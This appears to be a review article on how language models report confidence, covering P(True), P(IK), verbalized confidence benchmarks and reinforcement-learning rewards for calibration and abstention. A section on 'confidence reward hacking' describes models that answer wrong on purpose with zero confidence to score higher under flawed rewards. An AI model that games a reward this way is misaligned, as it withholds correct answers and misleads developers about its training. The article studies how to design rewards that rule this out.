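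*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" after reading a proposed answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability, before answering, that the model will get the question right. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) first demonstrated calibrated verbalized confidence, which is a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes in its output.

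P(True) and verbalized confidence usually apply to one response, while P(IK) applies to the question, so testing P(IK) means testing capability calibration. A high P(IK) does not always indicate knowledge, because some questions are easy to answer correctly by guessing. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number at random.

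### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 graded examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples mostly improved calibration and had little effect on AUROC.

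A model has trouble judging its own answers because it already assigns them high probability. One remedy is to include several other sampled answers in the prompt before asking about one of them. For example, if the proposed third US president is James Monroe, the model can compare that answer with two other samples that give Thomas Jefferson. Including five samples clearly improved the results on short answers but helped less with programs and worked solutions.

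For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network on questions it had already attempted 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds. After training on trivia alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On arithmetic, it ranked questions even better, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it was poorly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data cut that Brier score to 0.042.

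P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to the question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state this probability as a percentage in its reply, but dropped the approach when early experiments showed no major gain.

### How verbalized confidence became popular

Lin, Hilton and Evans used 10,000 examples to train GPT-3 to write its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They also found that putting 50 examples in the prompt, without any training, gave almost the same calibration. Those examples showed how often GPT-3 was right on each type of question, so this method also relied on graded answers.

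In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence without giving them examples. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model, all trained on human feedback, on about 2,800 questions. They found that verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the ECE. The method was also attractive because the companies behind the leading chat models often did not provide token probabilities.

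For the same reason, Tian and colleagues could not read those probabilities directly, so they estimated them from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives GPT-4's ECE. TruthfulQA is a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
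| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted with a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, converted with measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

When the prompt asked for a single guess and its probability, ECE fell by at least half in only three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, all on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses, with a probability for each, raised that count to eight. Tian and colleagues compare the improvement from asking for more guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

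A later comparison on open models gave the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Source of the confidence | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the letters A to D | 0.06 | 0.22 |
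| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

These figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65. The letter probabilities have an advantage in this test because they add up to 1, so they can't all be high. P(True) has no such constraint, but it still did far better than the stated percentages. For open models of this size, token probabilities are a better choice than stated percentages if the developer can read them.

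### LifeEval and ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

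The overconfidence depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, the model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any prediction, so each stated probability can be compared with the real one instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. On average, the models stated 34% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

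The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the chat models. Their estimates were also finer-grained. About 61% were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. Their confidence followed the real probability more closely too, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48.

Some of this lead may come from memorized data. Michael and colleagues found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used the actual life tables in about 71% of their replies, and o3 in half. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had an ECE of 0.04, so memorization doesn't explain all of the lead. Reasoning models were also unreliable on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96% when it rated a set of ready-made answers, of which 52% were right.

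*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the results. Its last column divides the Brier score by a(1 − a) to adjust for accuracy.

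| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score / a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 1.48 |
| One human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |

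ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, and they give that title to Claude Opus 4.6. The two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, so that measure alone hardly supports the ranking. Adjusting for accuracy does support it, because Gemini owes more of its good score to answering more questions correctly. On ECE, the differences between the top three models are within the variation between runs.

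Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, had the weakest result. It did far worse than it would have by stating 55% every time, so a new release is not necessarily better calibrated than an older one. The human baseline is limited because it comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

### Results on newer models

Overconfidence persisted in models released later in 2026. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108 and confidence 10 percentage points above its accuracy. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 60 points.

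Newer models can look well calibrated on easy questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read values from charts with 97% accuracy and stated 98% confidence on average. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89%. The models made more mistakes when they had to search a folder of financial documents, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The tests had only 34 chart questions and 41 document questions.

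The hardest test so far uses a form of P(IK) stated in words. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The model then spent almost three weeks on them. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open at the time of the forecast. The average forecast was 62%, but the model solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09.

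The forecasts still carried some information. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes its standard error was about 0.1.

Letting the model choose its own problems may have widened the gap. Keeping only the high forecasts keeps more of the overestimates than of the underestimates, so a forecaster whose errors cancel out over all problems would look overconfident on this list. A calibrated forecaster would not be affected, since its 60% forecasts would come true 60% of the time whichever problems it left out.

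### Choices that change the number

Rewording the confidence request can change the result more than rewording the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions of the request, varying the scale and using "probability", "certainty" or "confidence". It reports a stability score of 0.913 across these versions, compared with 0.986 across different prompts for the answer itself.

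*Look It Up* (2025) found less sensitivity to phrasing in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Two phrasings of the same request gave scores with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions. However, the correlation would be perfect even if one phrasing always gave scores 20 points higher than the other, and at least one set of scores would then be miscalibrated.

The choice of scale also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that models use only a small part of the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each of the six main models tested used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model, while a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. The gains were modest (from 0.92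 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 on a measure where 1 is ideal) and were in discrimination, not calibration.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that having ChatGPT reason before stating its confidence made little difference. Reasoning first seems to help models trained to reason. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, though high effort brought no further gain (0.121).

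Reasoning also makes token probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next-token probability of C is close to 1, however weak the argument was. Michael and colleagues noticed this in their data and advise caution with such comparisons. Verbalized confidence avoids this problem because the model can still write a low number after naming its answer.

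A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and P(True) was 16 points higher. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the average ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.10 for P(True), and any user can do this with a second request.

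Averaging several replies removes random variation but not a shared bias. If a model states confidences c₁ to c_n in the same answer, with average c̄, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

(c̄ − y)² = average of (c_i − y)² − variance of the c_i

Averaging the confidences from several replies never gives a worse Brier score than the average of the replies' individual scores, but it improves on that average only by the variance of the confidences. Suppose four replies give the same wrong answer with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.70. Their Brier scores average 0.734, and the averaged confidence of 0.85 scores 0.723. Averaging can also produce values between the round numbers that models often give, which may separate answers that would otherwise tie. If the replies contain different answers, averaging all their confidences is the wrong calculation, and the developer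 first has to group the answers by meaning.

### Hedging in words

People rarely ask for a percentage, and a phrase such as "probably" fits more naturally into an answer. To test such phrases, researchers have to convert them into numbers. Tian and colleagues took the numbers either from a survey of 123 people or from the model's accuracy when it used each phrase. The second method is histogram binning with phrases as the bins, so it needs graded answers. It gave GPT-4 the lowest ECE on two of the three datasets.

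Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, studied hedges in ordinary sentences. They collected human ratings of thousands of sentences and trained a small model to convert a sentence into a confidence score. They compared three prompts: a plain question, a question with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and a request for a number. The results below are for SimpleQA.

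| | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, ECE | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, ECE | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Without an instruction, most models' hedges were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all, so the better format depends on the model. The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence, while the ECE figures exclude refusals.

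Readers may misread even a well-chosen hedge. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one person and 70% to another. A numerical confidence is safer if a program or a person will act on it.

### Is asking enough?

Tian and colleagues' title suggests that asking a model for its confidence is enough to get a calibrated estimate. Kapoor and colleagues' (2024) title, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, suggests the opposite. They disagree partly about whether a model lacks the information needed for a good estimate or has it but fails to report it.

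Prompting alone is not enough to get useful confidence scores from small chat models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Rescaling can't help much when nearly all the scores are the same. The entropy of the same models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. This is a good argument for training, since the models contain information that prompting doesn't bring out.

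Large models do better. In Dai and Wang's tests, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was between 0.74 and 0.88, and GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.08. For short questions, the confidence scores are good enough to decide which answers to check first. Developers who want probabilities can rescale the scores using graded answers.

The hard-easy effect limits how well such a rescaling transfers between tasks. On true-or-false trivia, Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 92% and was right 84% of the time. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, it stated an average of 83% and was right 99% of the time. One correction can't fix both, so a developer who relies on prompting needs graded answers from each kind of task the model will be used for.

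## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Unlike rescaling and better prompts, training changes the model itself, and it can improve the confidence the model reports. But the standard method for training models to reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not take confidence into account. The model attempts questions with known answers, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model reports. "I don't know" earns 0, so even a confident guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

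The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm makes responses with rewards above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If the reward depends only on correctness, right answers in the group get the same boost whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, and wrong answers get the same penalty at 10% as at 99%.

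### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to calibration

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on questions paired with the right option. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 commonsense questions or 500 content-moderation examples, then tested each model on that dataset and on an unseen one for the same task. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the 8-billion-parameter model.

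| Test set | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, ECE 0.168 | 81.3%, ECE 0.060 | 83.8%, ECE 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 91.6%, ECE 0.072 | 91.8%, ECE 0.043 | 94.4%, ECE 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, ECE 0.173 | 88.1%, ECE 0.039 | 88.8%, ECE 0.107 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 83.6%, ECE 0.155 | 86.8%, ECE 0.068 | 86.2%, ECE 0.135 |

Across all model sizes and datasets, RLVR gave about 3 percentage points more accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but much worse calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues' figures show that the models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR and remained so afterward, although they write that RLVR produces extremely overconfident models. ECE fell slightly because accuracy rose, since ECE is close to the error rate when nearly every confidence is close to 1. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model had an error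 rate of 16.2% and an ECE of 14.8%.

The two kinds of model aren't fully comparable, because the RLVR models reason before they answer and the fine-tuned ones answer immediately. Reasoning first pushes the decision token's probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models and found no well-calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to favour. Their method adjusts the decision token's probability directly during training, which reduces ECE by up to 9 percentage points while keeping RLVR's accuracy.

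### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to predict their own grades. They collected answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, marked each one right or wrong, and tested three ways of learning from the marks:

- **Probe.** A small network reads the model's last hidden state and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The model itself doesn't change.
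- **LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small number of trainable weights to the model, so training can also change the hidden states that the probe reads.
- **LoRA with a prompt.** The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and training adjusts the probability of "yes". This is P(True) with training.

The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probe alone beat the methods without training. When the options were removed and the models had to write their own answers, good results required both LoRA and the prompt. Among the methods without training, sampling gave good calibration but weak discrimination, while stated confidence discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. The ECE of prompted confidence did not improve as models became more accurate, and even the best prompted model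 had a lower AUROC than the weakest fine-tuned one.

Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty during training for drifting away from the original model's predictions, which cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed (70.2% to 71.6%).

Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, so a small team could use the method. It also transferred fairly well to new kinds of questions. The confidence scores were about as good in the social sciences as in other subjects, even though the training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences. Models trained on multiple-choice questions also did well on open-ended ones. When a question had no known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than the untrained ones.

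Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no programming. On 62 easy coding problems, AUROC rose for all three models tested. ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21 for Mistral 7B but rose slightly for the other two. One of those, Llama 2 7B, solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so its figures are not very informative.

A model could predict its grades by learning which topics it usually gets wrong, without assessing the answer. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the graded answers with incorrect ones. Models trained this way gave confidence scores about as good as the probe's and much worse than those from normal training. Normally trained models had therefore learned something about both which questions are hard and whether an answer fits its question. Little of what they learned was specific to their own answers. Mistral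 7B was better at judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B was, so a developer can train an open model to score a closed model's answers.

### A reward for being right and calibrated

Kapoor and colleagues left the answering model as it was and used a second set of weights to produce the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train one model to do both. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence c. With y for the grade (1 or 0), the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

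reward = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected correctness is p. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast. Subtracting gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The model maximizes its expected score by reporting a confidence c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected score is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance has an expected score of 0.25. Claiming 100% confidence in the second answer would reduce its expected score to 0.

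The log score is a proper scoring rule too, but it doesn't work as a replacement. Correctness plus the log score gives an honest answer an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets exactly 0, because the stated confidence matches the outcome perfectly. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

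### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. They describe a reward by two functions: f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. They set three requirements:

1. f rises with confidence and g falls.
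2. The expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), is highest at c = p.
3. The expected reward of an honest answer, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

The second requirement means the slope of the expected reward must be zero at c = p, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. These terms then drop out of the derivative of the honest answer's expected reward, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), leaving a slope of f(p) − g(p). A right answer must therefore receive at least as much reward as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence.

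A quick test of a reward is whether a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is 0. RLCR's reward just passes, because both answers earn 0. If the Brier score counts double, the right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the model gains by failing on purpose whenever its probability of being right, p, is below 0.5. With the log score, a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity. Limiting how low the stated confidence can go and giving the log score less weight solves this problem.

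Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the table gives the model's accuracy on a version with some of the paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
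| Correctness + double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a difficult mathematics dataset, but the double Brier score did hardly any harm on BigMath, an easier one. A developer who tests a flawed reward only on easy questions may therefore miss the problem.

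One reward that met all three requirements, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33% during training. Tan and colleagues also designed some rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained with these rewards mostly erred in the intended direction, which could help a developer for whom one kind of error is worse.

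*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train only the confidence tokens that follow an answer the model has already given. The reward is a log score, so 90% confidence gives a reward of −0.11 if the answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues, who describe the reward as a clipped log loss, object that optimizing only calibration can reduce accuracy, because a model might learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. This is less of a concern when the answer is fixed before the reward applies. But the reward does not improve the answers either, and the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence, so accuracy still needs to be checked after training.

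### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, and the other used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on similar questions and on five or six unseen datasets, including trivia, science and commonsense questions. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

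| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unseen | AUROC, unseen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
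| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model had an error rate of 37%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same error rate that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would have the same ECE and AUROC. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and removed almost all of the calibration error on familiar questions.

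The HotpotQA result looks less impressive by the Brier score. The model scored 0.21, while always stating its average accuracy of 62% would have scored 0.235. Its confidence scores match its accuracy very well, but they separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately.

RLCR's ECE on unseen datasets was 0.21 to 0.25, about half that of RLVR but still too high to treat the model's stated confidence as a probability. On these datasets the model also gave high confidence to several answers that contradict each other. Training the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training reduced ECE on unseen data to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training.

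The improvement comes mainly from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249.

Other researchers have had less success with RLCR. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used it on a Qwen model that already reasoned at length. The resulting model's average ECE on mathematics was 0.189, worse than the 0.130 they got by training a probe on an ordinary RLVR model. Changing the weight of the Brier score improved either accuracy or calibration but worsened the other.

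One likely cause is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out for confidence values. If all eight responses to a question state 95%, their rewards differ only by whether the answer is right. Training can't move the model toward stating 40%, even when 40% would have received a higher reward, because no response states it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after RLCR, stated confidence clusters on a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers. The paper proposes reading confidence from the network as a continuous number, which training can adjust directly, and finds that this improves accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

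The Brier term may also matter less when the reward contains other terms about confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage at several levels of risk and for diversity. With these added, removing the Brier reward made little difference or helped.

### Rewarding intermediate steps

Wang and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), rewards the model for making its progress easier to judge. It works as follows:

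1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points. At each point, make the model answer immediately, several times, and record how often it is right.
2. At the same points, have a small probe estimate the chance of success from the model's hidden state.
3. Take the probe's average confidence at the points where at least half of the forced answers were right, and subtract its average at the other points. This difference is the margin.
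4. Reward the model for a correct final answer plus a small multiple of the margin.

If the probe gives 0.8 and 0.7 at two promising points and 0.4 and 0.3 at two unpromising ones, the margin is the difference between the averages, 0.75 − 0.35, or 0.40. The margin is not a proper scoring rule, since values of 1 and 0 would always give the highest reward. But the probe produces these values, and it is trained separately with a log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. The model can increase the margin only by producing reasoning whose success is easier for the probe to predict.

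All the models in the next table started from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and were trained on mathematics. The last three columns cover programming, logic and science, which were not part of that training.

| | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, LiveCodeBench | ECE, LogiQA | ECE, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (probe) | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.336 | 0.263 |
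| RLVR (probe) | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.054 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 61.0% | 0.189 | 0.218 | 0.404 | 0.517 |
| RLCM (probe) | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.051 | 0.145 | 0.044 |

RLCM kept nearly all of RLVR's gain in accuracy and had the lowest ECE in every column. Its lead over RLCR is partly due to how confidence was read, since even the plain RLVR model did better than RLCR once it had a probe. A fairer test compared four rewards using the same probe. On the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, ECE was 0.317 with a Brier reward on the final answer, 0.171 with a Brier reward on the intermediate points and 0.123 with the margin. On the 2024 questions, it was 0.224, 0.064 and 0.061. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding intermediate steps, and replacing the Brier score with a margin added a smaller, less consistent gain.

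RLCM was less well calibrated than RLCR on MATH-500, where the model was right 89% of the time. RLCM was underconfident there and had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.065 for RLCR. It also needs many extra forced answers during training and access to hidden states afterwards.

### Training a model to abstain

Some developers want the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a number. The simplest reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for help with homework, which sets the threshold at 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies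 the reward for abstaining. It finds that moderate values can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the version with λ = 1 for using a 50% threshold regardless of question difficulty. In its alternative, the reward for abstaining is 1 when every attempt at a question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on very hard questions and to answer very easy ones, but abstaining and answering still have the same expected reward when half the attempts succeed.

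Abstention can also stall training. If every response to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no gradient to train on. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) lists reports of models that fell into an "abstention trap" and of models that lost the refusals they had learned.

A fixed λ also gives the model a single tolerance for error, although users differ in how much error they will accept. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to make this tolerance adjustable by putting a random threshold t in each prompt, telling the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. This failed because Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model they trained, abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It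 abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence c and left the decision to a simple rule: answer if c is at least t, and otherwise abstain. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstention 2t − 1, so that answering pays exactly when p is above t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

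wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

In each line, the first term comes from the thresholds at which the model answers, and the bracketed term comes from the thresholds at which it abstains. These lines are exactly the rewards of RLCR. A model trained with RLCR therefore learns to serve users with every tolerance for error at once, and each user can set a threshold after training.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model can abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On hard mathematics problems, the gain on a log scale was 0.81 for their small model and 0.21 for GPT-5. The gain is relative to each model's own starting ratio, so the small model didn't necessarily give more right answers. On SimpleQA, whose questions are unlike the training problems, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although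 its accuracy was much lower.

### Matching the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train for a different target, faithful calibration, which means that the confidence a model states matches how consistently it gives the same answer across samples. A model that names the same wrong capital in 95% of samples and states 95% confidence is perfectly faithful but badly calibrated, because at most 5% of its answers are correct.

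Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), has the model attach a confidence to each sentence. The reward is mostly for faithfulness, with smaller parts for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. Responses that are more faithful than the group's average then get a larger boost, multiplied by 1 + Z, where

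Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If 80% of the scores are faithful and the model predicted 50%, Z is 0.91 and the boost is 1.91 times as large. A perfect prediction would make it twice as large.

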